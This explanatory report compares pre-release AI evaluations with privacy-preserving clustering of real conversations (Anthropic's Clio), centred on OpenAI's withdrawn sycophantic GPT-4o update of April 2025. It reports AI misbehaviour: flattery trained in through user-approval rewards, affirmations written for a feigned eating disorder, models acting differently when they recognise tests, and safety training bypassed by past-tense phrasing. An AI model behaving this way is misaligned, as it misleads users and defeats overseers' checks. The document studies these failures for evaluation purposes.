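# Privacy-preserving analysis of real AI conversations as a check on pre-release evaluations

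## What tests before release can show, and what real conversations add

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a large language model, a program that learned from a vast amount of text how to reply to what users type. Before developers release a new model, or a new version of an old one, they test its behaviour and abilities. Any such test is called a pre-release evaluation. Deployment traffic is the conversations that real users have with the model after release, on subjects such as tax forms, homework, broken code and troubled marriages.

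Developers choose the prompts for their tests, so they mostly learn about the behaviours they thought to test. Privacy-preserving analysis of real conversations aims to find the behaviours they missed. Software summarises a large sample of chats, groups similar ones and shows analysts only the groups, so nobody has to read an individual conversation. Anthropic published such a system, Clio, in December 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. How much this analysis can add depends on what the pre-release tests already show, which varies considerably from test to test.

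### The checks before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly full list of the checks the company runs. OpenAI published it after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that flattered its users.

Many of the numbers come from offline evaluations, in which the developer runs the model on a fixed set of prompts, without live users, and scores the replies. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Some questions have a right answer that a simple program can check. For less clear-cut qualities, the developer needs a grader, a model instructed to label or score a conversation for one defined behaviour. Both methods measure only the scored properties of the model's replies to those prompts.

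Safety evaluations often have the same form, but with more hostile prompts. In 2025, the evaluations that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with the harm a malicious user might do. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide or health. It had evaluations for hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release, so a developer may release a model with faults it has already measured.

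In red-teaming, people or automated systems try to make the model do something it should not. A successful attack proves that a failure exists and shows one way to trigger it, but not how often ordinary users would trigger it by accident.

Expert trials are less structured. OpenAI's staff talk with each new model, in what they call "vibe checks", to get a sense of whether it responds helpfully and respectfully. These testers can notice faults that nobody thought to list in advance. But there are few of them, and their impressions are hard to weigh against good test scores.

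The last test is the A/B test, in which the developer gives the new model to a small share of live users and compares their reactions with those of everyone else. Strictly, the model has by then reached some of the public. Unlike in earlier tests, the conversations are real, but the developer looks at aggregate figures: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies side by side, and patterns of usage. These show whether people liked the model and kept using it, but not whether the replies were good for them.

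### Prevalence as a weighted average

What a developer would like to know before release is a behaviour's prevalence, the share of conversations in which it will occur. Divide all traffic into contexts, such as relationship advice or debugging. For each context c, let p(c) be its share of traffic and m(c) the rate at which the model misbehaves there. The prevalence P is then

P = Σ p(c) × m(c)

where the sum runs over every context. It is an average of the misbehaviour rates, weighted by how much people use the model for each purpose.

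Nobody running an offline evaluation has p(c) to work with unless the prompts are a fair sample of traffic. The designers pick prompts, and their picking fixes a different mix, q(c). The result of the evaluation is

E = Σ q(c) × m(c)

and they get even this only for behaviours that have a grader. Subtract one from the other and the error is Σ [p(c) − q(c)] × m(c). It vanishes if the two mixes agree, or if the model misbehaves equally often everywhere (errors in different contexts can also cancel by luck). The dangerous case is a context where the model does unusually badly and which the designers left thin.

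Suppose a model tells people in relationship trouble that their partner is to blame, whatever the facts. It does this in 40% of relationship-advice chats and nowhere else. These chats make up 3% of the model's traffic, but the test set contains none, so the measured rate of the fault is 0%. The rate after release is 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.012, or 1.2%. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that is 120,000 faulty conversations daily. Adding a hundred thousand test prompts in the same mix would still give 0%, and would make that result look more certain.

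A test can also overestimate how often a fault occurs. If the designers had worried about this fault and made relationship advice half of the test set, they would have measured a rate of 20%, almost seventeen times the rate in deployment.

A lopsided mix can be sensible. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators across the industry combine synthetic and hand-written prompts with real ones selected for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Very few people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, but a developer wants to know m(c) for that request however small p(c) is. The mix causes problems when someone reads E as a forecast of P.

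### Three ways of missing a behaviour

The two formulas differ in the mix, which is one way a test can miss a behaviour. A test can also miss it because nobody measures m(c), or because m(c) has a different value in testing than in use. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others.

An evaluation can miss a fault because nobody measures it. If an invented test set includes exactly the right proportion of relationship advice but the replies are scored only for grammar and politeness, the results will look clean even when 40% of those replies contain the fault. OpenAI was roughly in this position in April 2025, when it had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the cost of accuracy or the user's interests. A/B tests have real users and about the right mix of contexts, but they can fail in the same way because thumbs-up and thumbs-down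 ratings are a poor measure of most faults. A grader can also measure something other than what it is supposed to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points to multiple-choice tests on which models reach the right answer by shortcuts, which inflates their scores.

In other cases the behaviour has a grader but the tests use the wrong mix of contexts, as in the original example. Designers cannot list every use, and small differences in wording can matter. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past a model's safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. They also cite a study of models fine-tuned (trained further) to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as more reliable models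 on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use for comparison. The report takes this to imply that some harms surface only in deployment, which seems a little strong, since the researchers found these errors in an experiment. The study is better evidence that the usual benchmarks leave out the conversations where warmth causes these errors. The report also gives a more relevant medical example, in which models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

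The third possibility is that the model or its users act differently under test. If the invented test set had the right mix and a good grader, but the model recognised the test and blamed the partner in only 5% of the relationship chats, the measured rate would be 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.15%, an eighth of the true rate. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and researchers have begun to measure it. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. Testers also behave differently from real users. A tester who plays a husband in a failing marriage has no marriage at stake, so he may stop after three messages, where a real husband would come back every night for a month. The test would then miss a fault that grows over a long exchange.

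In 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* calls the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap", and concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder since its first edition in January 2025. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI give three limits of traditional evaluations: test suites are too narrow, their prompts come from a distorted slice of possible inputs, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested. The first two limits both concern the mix of contexts. They treat the absence of a measurement separately, as an "auditing problem" that remains even when the sample of conversations is representative.

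A random sample of deployment traffic has the right mix of conversations, p(c), and comes mostly from people with something at stake. It therefore largely corrects for the wrong mix and the artificial setting of pre-release tests. It doesn't solve the measurement problem by itself, because a person or program still has to notice the fault. And by the time an analyst can study traffic from a new model, the 120,000 bad conversations a day are already happening, unless the developer finds a way to try the new model on old conversations first.

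### Why developers do not simply read the logs

A developer has the transcripts on its own servers, at least for a while. In *Clio*, the paper in which Anthropic introduced the system, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) give several reasons against having staff read them. Users tell AI systems private things about themselves and their employers. The reading is repetitive, and some of it would distress staff. There are also far too many transcripts to read, since users were already sending millions of messages a day in 2024.

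A reviewer who read one conversation a minute for eight hours a day would get through 480 daily, and would need about 2,080 working days, or some eight years, to read a million. For a common fault, though, scale is the weaker objection to manual review. A random sample of a thousand chats would contain about twelve cases of the invented relationship fault, and two people could read the sample in little more than a day. They might well spot the pattern, but only by reading a thousand strangers' conversations, several dozen of them about their marriages. The main objections to manual review of common behaviours are therefore privacy and the strain on reviewers, while for rare behaviours the volume becomes decisive as well.

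Clio uses a model to read conversations and shows people only descriptions of groups of similar ones. Tamkin and colleagues present the system as a complement to evaluations and red-teaming, which can only test for "issues we think to look for". Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post announcing the system, makes the same case to a general audience.

### Ratings, complaints and public datasets

Thumbs ratings are a cheaper source of evidence about use. They cost the developer almost nothing and come from real conversations. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since user feedback can favour agreeable replies. A man may be delighted when a chatbot tells him that his wife is to blame, for example, so sycophantic replies in particular can be rated as good ones.

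Complaints carry more information because users explain what happened, and they may reveal a fault that nobody at the company had imagined. But people complain only when they notice a fault and mind it enough to write. Complaints are therefore a good way to find failures that annoy people, such as refusals or broken code, but a poor way to find failures that please them. They also don't show how common a failure is, since a hundred angry messages could come from a hundred bad conversations or from a hundred thousand.

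Researchers outside the companies have no ratings or logs, so they mostly rely on two public collections. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built one of them, *WildChat*, by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models through a public website. In exchange, users agreed on two successive screens that the researchers could collect and publish their chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the site collected just over a million conversations in 68 languages from about 205,000 internet addresses. The researchers removed names and other identifying details before release.

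These are real conversations, but the people in them are an unusual group. Zhao and colleagues think that most of them had links to the IT community, because of where the site was hosted, and that anonymity attracted people who wanted to say things they would not say under an account. At least one of two automatic classifiers labelled 10.5% of user messages toxic, mostly for sexual content. Both classifiers flagged only 3.7%, but when the researchers checked messages that only one had flagged, most were toxic. Even in real conversations, the measured prevalence of a behaviour depends on the grader.

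The other collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), contains a million conversations with 25 models, gathered between April and August 2023. They came from a free demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors can put the same question to two anonymous models and compare the answers. Most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out the latest models, and nearly half of the conversations are with a single open model, Vicuna-13B. The release leaves out the users' votes on which answer was better. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of the English part of the collection, treats the chats as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models. The collection therefore shares a weakness of pre-release tests that real conversations should avoid, because its users are themselves running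 tests.

Anthropic compared both collections with its own traffic. Tamkin and colleagues found that coding made up 15 to 25% of conversations in all three, but the rest looked quite different. WildChat had many requests to write prompts for image generators, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations in which users explicitly tested what a model could or would do. Each public dataset has its own mix of conversations, so a rate measured on it is one more E. That rate may still be useful, since Williams and colleagues found WildChat a weaker but informative stand-in for ChatGPT traffic.

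Both collections are also getting old, and adding newer data has caused problems. An enlarged release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but its later months contain huge spikes in daily conversations and in the number of IP addresses they come from. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studies how people's use of chatbots changes over time, attributes much of this to activity that was not conversation and uses only the data from before September 2024.

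## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is an unusually well-documented case of a model that did well in its pre-release evaluations and badly after release. OpenAI had put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and had revised it several times since, mainly to change its personality and make it more helpful. The company expected this update to be too subtle to need announcing in advance.

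### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began sending the update to users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Staff then spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as they had expected. To limit the damage quickly, they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) late that night. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version. The process took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

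Developers can change a system prompt in minutes, but doing so affects a model's replies less than further training does. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published at launch to describe the model's safety tests, later made this point. The new system prompt was a stopgap until OpenAI restored the old model.

Meanwhile, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, described several screenshots that users had posted. One user invented a trolley problem in which they had saved a toaster by sacrificing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT answered that this wasn't wrong, because the user had prioritized what mattered most to them. Another user remarked that a vase reminded him of a photograph by Josef Sudek, and ChatGPT called him "an absolute bloodhound of beauty". When a third complained that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, it praised the complaint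 as a sign of rare self-awareness. A fourth pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

At least two of these people were provoking the model on purpose, and everyone who shared a screenshot had picked a striking one. The screenshots prove that the fault existed but don't show how common it was, and the same is true of a successful red-teaming attack. OpenAI's two public explanations don't give a rate either. They describe a fault that went well beyond compliments, since the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter and earlier of the two, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

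### Why the model began to flatter

The cause is less certain than the timeline. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and nobody outside the company can rerun the training.

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI starts from a model that has already learned from a large body of text. It first trains this model on examples of ideal replies, written by people or by existing models. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely in future. The signals cover such things as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. The simplest way to write this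 down is as a weighted sum. If r_i(y) is the rating of reply y on signal i, and w_i is the weight of that signal, the total reward is

R(y) = Σ w_i × r_i(y)

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on a user's past conversations) and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

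An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering reply scores 0.6, so training on that signal alone favours honesty. Now add a new signal, with a fifth of the weight, on which the honest reply scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The honest reply still wins, by 0.74 to 0.66. A second new signal with the same scores and weight would give the same result if added alone. If both are added, the primary signal keeps only three fifths of the weight and the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

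OpenAI tests many of its adjustments separately before it merges them. In the example, every adjustment would pass its own test. Only an evaluation of the merged model that measured flattery could reveal the fault.

Memory may have played a smaller part. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. If memory does matter, testing the model without past conversations would miss its effect.

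OpenAI had at first given a simpler explanation, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The two accounts are consistent, because a thumbs-up records how a person feels about one reply just after reading it. It is less clear whether using the ratings in this way was new. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised in his blog post of 2 May 2025 that OpenAI seemed to be doing so for the first time, after collecting them for years. But OpenAI described thumbs ratings in its first explanation as a normal part of how it teaches its models, and in its second it called the April signal "additional", so it may have extended an old practice rather than started a new one.

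Sycophancy was a known risk before the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* notes that Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that training on human feedback does not remove sycophancy and may encourage models to keep it. A second Anthropic study, in 2023, found AI assistants repeating users' mistakes and fitting their answers to users' beliefs. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but the company had no launch test for it.

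### What each check found

The offline evaluation results were generally good, including those for behaviour. But a reply can score well on everything these evaluations measured, from mathematics to personality, and still call a foolish plan brilliant. OpenAI later concluded that the evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

The safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas sycophancy tends to hurt the person asking, who usually means no harm. OpenAI does not report separate results for these evaluations, but the update presumably passed, because OpenAI runs its safety checks before it tries a model on live users. The tests on suicide and health were more relevant to sycophancy, and the eating-disorder screenshot shows that a model's flattery can extend to such topics. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects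 the user back to themselves, but had not made either part of its launch process.

The experts who talked with the model came closest to finding the fault. Some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had listed sycophancy as something to look for, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* states that testers were instructed to concentrate on tone and style, which would mean that OpenAI had steered them away from the problem. OpenAI mentions no such instruction in its own account, which is the safer one to follow because it is the only first-hand account.

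In the A/B test that followed, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. They were real people asking their own questions, so neither an artificial setting nor badly chosen prompts can explain why OpenAI missed the problem. OpenAI missed it because it measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which can all improve when a model flatters people. It had also trained the update partly to earn thumbs-up and then judged it partly on thumbs-up, so a good result was likely whether the model had become more helpful or merely more pleasing.

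A larger A/B test would not have helped. It would have measured users' approval more precisely, but approval rises with flattery, so more real traffic could not have corrected the metric.

### Measurement and decision

Before the launch, the update had scored well in automated evaluations and users in A/B tests liked it, but a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI considered holding it back based on the experts' impressions alone, but released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI has since said this was the wrong decision. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts.

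None of the metrics the decision-makers saw measured how much the model flattered people. They did have some evidence of a problem, but they gave it too little weight.

It is easy to judge OpenAI too harshly for releasing the update after testers said it seemed "slightly off". The complaint was vague, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers say something similar about models that turn out to be fine. If some tester says this before every launch, a company that always held back in response would never release a model.

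Still, the A/B result was a poor reason to dismiss the experts, as a little probability shows. Suppose that their unease had left OpenAI with a 10% suspicion that the update was sycophantic. Suppose also that live users prefer an ordinary update to its predecessor 60% of the time, and a sycophantic one 80% of the time. After a favourable A/B test the suspicion should be

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.13

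It has gone up, from 10% to 13%. The figures are invented, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on them. As long as users like flattery at least as much as an ordinary improvement, their approval cannot count as evidence that a model isn't flattering them. Their approval was evidence of whether they enjoyed the new version, but OpenAI also used it to settle whether the model was flattering them.

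A launch test for sycophancy would have made the decision easy, so in that sense the measurement failure came first. But getting the decision right would have taken less work than fixing the measurement. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers to show which replies bothered them, then had someone look for the same problem in a few hundred replies from the A/B test. That would have taken days and required no new technology.

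### What revealed the fault

OpenAI says it found the problem by monitoring early usage, internal signals and user feedback in the two days after launch. It does not mention any system that groups conversations and looks for patterns. The incident shows that monitoring real use can reveal problems that tests missed, but it is not evidence that Clio or a similar system would have found this one. Sorting conversations by topic might well have hidden the flattery by scattering it across topics such as poems and business plans.

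Oddly, user feedback helped expose the problems with a model that had just done well in user feedback, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. Scale is probably part of the reason, since hundreds of millions of people will come across absurd replies that a small trial group never sees. The feedback probably also changed from A/B test totals to complaints with the offending reply attached. Some users may also have enjoyed the praise at first and tired of it within days, which would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback.

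The fault was blatant enough for users to notice without any special measurement, and enough of them disliked it to complain. A subtler form of sycophancy, in which the model agreed with people a little too often but never flattered them extravagantly, could have lasted much longer. A later section discusses how many conversations an analyst would need to sample to detect such a shift.

### What OpenAI promised

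In its longer explanation, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. The important commitment for the decision failure was to block launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing ...". Under that rule, the experts who were uneasy about the April update could have stopped it.

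The company also planned to improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments and to give more weight to hands-on testing. Volunteers would try some models and comment on them in an "alpha" phase before release. OpenAI would tell users about small updates as well as large ones and explain known limitations. In its first explanation, it had also said it would change its training by revising how it collects and uses feedback, so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

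Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than others. Results from a new test usually appear in a system card, but a decision to hold back an update because three testers disliked it may never become public. The public record therefore mostly shows whether OpenAI fixed its measurements.

OpenAI also admitted that its evaluations would never catch everything, and that real-world use helps it find problems involving subtle changes of tone or style. It had been slow to recognise how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. In the notation of the previous section, p(c) for personal advice had grown, and the tests did not reflect the increase. A developer can only notice such a shift by looking at what people use the model for.

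### How OpenAI measured sycophancy in GPT-5

The first detailed results came in August 2025 with GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor. OpenAI took conversations representative of real use, had the model respond, and scored each response for sycophancy. It used that score as a reward signal in training to reduce the flattery that a new signal had encouraged in April.

OpenAI then measured the result in two ways. The offline evaluation used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic but were chosen because they seemed likely to provoke a bad response, so its scores don't estimate how often bad responses occur in real use. GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The fast version of GPT-5, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 0.040.

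The live measurement is more relevant to the events of April. During early A/B tests of the unreleased gpt-5-main, OpenAI measured how many of a random sample of its responses to real users were sycophantic. Compared with the most recent GPT-4o, prevalence was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users. The same kind of trial had misled the company four months earlier, when it relied on whether users liked the replies, but this time it checked the replies for sycophancy directly.

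The offline score for gpt-5-main was 64% below GPT-4o's, not far from the live reductions, so the test set was a fair guide to the size of the change for this pair of models. This is only one comparison, though, and OpenAI called the live figures preliminary.

The live figures are also relative. A 69% reduction would take a rate of 10% down to 3.1%, and a rate of 1% down to 0.31%. Those outcomes are very different on a service used by hundreds of millions of people, and the card doesn't show which is closer to the actual rate.

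A further worry is that OpenAI trained the model on a sycophancy score and then assessed it for sycophancy. If the graders were alike, the model may have learned to avoid whatever the grader recognises, much as the April update learned to elicit thumbs-up ratings. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also warns that such training may produce flattery that people fail to notice, which would be more dangerous. It still counts the change as a large short-term improvement because the earlier flattery was so crude, and that seems right. A sycophancy score is a much better target than a thumbs-up, but a developer also needs some evidence independent of that score, such as ratings by people who did not help design the grader.

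The GPT-5 results also show how little the rollback had achieved. It removed the conspicuous excess but left much of GPT-4o's ordinary sycophancy. The results compare gpt-5-main with the latest GPT-4o, which OpenAI had put in place after withdrawing the April version. If gpt-5-main cut sycophancy by 69 to 75%, this later GPT-4o must have been sycophantic three to four times as often as gpt-5-main.

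GPT-4o's reputation did not recover. OpenAI has since retired the model, and by October 2026 people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over harm they attribute to it, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. That reporting links long ChatGPT conversations to several deaths, including at least seven suicides, though Digital Trends cautions that these links do not establish that the chatbot caused any of the deaths. The reporting covers GPT-4o in general, not just the few days of the April update.

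### What OpenAI measures in 2026

After GPT-5, OpenAI's published tests moved towards the most serious consequences of an over-agreeable chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model. The company had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and reported 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted. It also created new test sets, including one for emotional reliance, or unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health to its standard pre-deployment safety review. The mental health category covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

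By 2026 these tests had become more lifelike. OpenAI used simulated users to test GPT-5.5 Instant, the everyday chat model it released in May and, according to its *GPT-5.6* (2026), replaced in August. A simulated user reacts to each reply, so the conversation can go wrong gradually, and a grader checks every message from the model instead of only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the results as largely comparable to those of the previous model, with a drop on emotional reliance that was not statistically significant. OpenAI also reviewed safety during live experiments and saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It committed to monitoring the model after launch and investigating why its offline and live results differed. In April 2025, by contrast, both kinds of test had looked good.

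OpenAI has also used user feedback in a safer way. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test built from past conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. OpenAI uses the flags to choose the conversations, and a separate grader decides whether the new model gets the facts right. For the same model, OpenAI also replayed recent ChatGPT conversations to estimate rates of disallowed content and deception, a method discussed in a separate section below.

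OpenAI's September system card for its strongest model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), follows the same pattern. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI also tested whether Astra misrepresents its own work in coding tasks, and replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool. Some tests of behaviour can now hold a model back, as the company had promised in 2025. Astra had to pass new alignment evaluations before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. However, OpenAI introduced these because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not because of concerns about flattery.

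The safety, health and alignment results in these three cards include no separate score for sycophancy. Emotional reliance overlaps with it but is narrower. The simulated conversations measure the share of messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, and a model may praise a weak poem or endorse a poor business plan without violating any of them. OpenAI also makes these conversations deliberately difficult and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The results can show that one model handles a crisis better than another, but not how often ordinary users get flattery instead of an honest answer. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi called that model's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's and thought it revealed relatively little about the model.

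OpenAI may track sycophancy internally without publishing the results. It has also developed a newer benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts. Digital Trends reports that the benchmark covers emergencies as well as everyday conversations about relationships and stress, where too much agreement can harden a mistaken belief. Transluce, an outside nonprofit laboratory, also found progress, judging GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. But when OpenAI described its progress on sycophancy in October 2026, it cited a reduction of more than two-thirds from GPT-4o to GPT-5. That figure matches its live measurement from August 2025, of a model that was by then several generations old.

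## How conversations are turned into clusters

Anthropic built Clio partly to find things that nobody has thought to look for, unlike flattery in GPT-5, which OpenAI could measure because it was already aware of the problem. Clio does this by sorting conversations into clusters, which are groups of conversations whose summaries are similar in meaning.

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with conversations from the public WildChat collection. In one, a player of the Roblox game Jailbreak asks why their crew would want to play ranked three-a-side matches while the top crews are online rather than offline. They add that they don't want generic answers about improving their skills.

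### Sampling and summarising

An analyst first chooses which conversations to study, usually a random sample of Claude traffic. Clio can sample conversations directly, which gives each one the same chance of being chosen. It can also pick at random from all of Claude's replies and keep one per conversation, which makes a conversation with 40 replies about twenty times as likely to be included as one with two. A fault that appears only in long conversations will look more common if Clio samples replies than if it samples conversations.

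The analyst can also narrow the sample before clustering. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude labeled each conversation as related or unrelated to US politics or voting, and Clio clustered only those labeled related. A related conversation that Claude mislabeled could not appear in any cluster.

Next, Clio extracts facets from each conversation, which are single attributes such as the number of turns, the language or the topic. A simple program can count turns, but most facets need a model to read the conversation and answer a question about it. For the WildChat examples, the question was what the user was asking the assistant to do. Tamkin and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, and instructed it to answer in English, in at most two sentences, and to leave out names and other identifying details.

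According to the resulting summary, the Jailbreak player wants reasons why their crew "might want to engage in ranked 3v3 matches against top crews", beyond improving their skills. This is close, but the player asked about timing and the summary is about opponents. The comparison between playing when the top crews are online and when they are offline has disappeared. Clio groups conversations by their summaries from this point on, so no later stage can restore it. (The model also kept the name of the game, although its instructions ruled out proper nouns.)

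A model summarizing a conversation can invent details, take sarcasm literally or misunderstand slang. In Anthropic's own checks, the most common error was leaving out some of the user's requests when summarizing long conversations on several topics. If some of the requests were harmful, the model tended to include those and omit the others.

One way around this is to cut long conversations into pieces. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), a study of how people and AI systems work together, divides each conversation into chunks of, for example, 10 or 20 turns and labels every coherent chunk separately. But it then gives the whole conversation the label that most chunks received. If someone debugs code for eighty turns and talks about a failing marriage for ten, the final label still leaves out the marriage. Keeping the chunks separate would avoid this, but the analyst would then count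 chunks instead of conversations.

### Embeddings and k-means

To compare summaries by meaning, Clio converts each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that act as coordinates for a point in space. The program that produces the embeddings was trained on more than a billion pairs of texts to place texts with similar meanings close together. The Jailbreak summary should land near a question about climbing the rankings in another game, even if the two share few words, and far from a question about tax forms.

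Clio then groups the points with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The analyst sets the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

J = Σ_j Σ_{x in C_j} ‖x − μ_j‖²

Here C_j is the set of points in cluster j, μ_j is their average position, or centre, and ‖x − μ_j‖ is the distance from a point x to that centre. J is the total squared distance between the summaries and the centres of their clusters. The algorithm begins with k provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points, assigns the points again, and repeats until nothing changes. Neither step can increase J, so the algorithm eventually stops, but the grouping it reaches depends on the starting centres and may not be the best possible.

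For millions of conversations, k can reach many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they would help an abuser work out how much coordinated activity could occur without forming its own cluster.

Tamkin and colleagues describe the types of conversation as a continuum with no natural gaps, but k-means has to draw boundaries across it. It also puts every point in a cluster, including points that are far from everything else. An outlier in a cluster of a hundred barely shifts the centre and gets a name that describes the other ninety-nine.

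Small groups of unusual chats have a similar problem, and the formula for J explains why. If two groups of a and b points have centres a distance d apart, giving each its own cluster instead of a shared one reduces J by

[ab / (a + b)] × d²

Suppose that ten unusual conversations lie 0.5 away from 990 ordinary ones. Separating them reduces J by (10 × 990 / 1,000) × 0.25, or about 2.5. Suppose also that a popular topic has 10,000 conversations that would split into two equal halves only 0.1 apart. That split reduces J by (5,000 × 5,000 / 10,000) × 0.01, or 25. If the algorithm has one cluster to spare, dividing the popular topic reduces J about ten times as much as separating the unusual conversations, even though the topic's two halves are nearly the same and the unusual conversations are quite different from their neighbours.

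Increasing the number of clusters, k, makes the topics more specific. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) clustered 295,000 chats into 150 topics because it found an earlier study's 20 too coarse. But a larger k also makes the clusters smaller, and Clio protects privacy by discarding any cluster with too few users or conversations.

### Naming, grouping and mapping the clusters

At this stage a cluster is only a set of points. To name it, Clio gives a stronger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 version) 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it. The model writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that fits the first set but not the second. It named the Jailbreak player's cluster "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", which suits the question well.

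*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* named each topic using 30 of its messages, the ten nearest the centre and twenty chosen at random. Messages near the centre were often almost identical even when the topic as a whole was varied, so names based on them alone would have been too narrow. The researchers also read all 30 messages to check that each topic made sense. Clio's analysts can't do this with ordinary users' conversations. They depend on a name written under instructions to reflect most of the summaries, not just one or two, so a few strange conversations in a cluster normally won't affect its name.

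Thousands of clusters are hard to browse in a flat list, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions and uses k-means again to group them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, few enough for Claude to read together. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, then merges duplicates across neighbourhoods, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category to reflect the clusters assigned to it. Clio repeats this process until only a few categories remain at the top.

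The number of clusters shrinks by roughly the same factor at each level. With L levels, n_base clusters at the bottom and n_top at the top, each level has (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)) times as many clusters as the level below. With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the factor is (1/100)^(1/2) = 1/10, so the middle level has 100.

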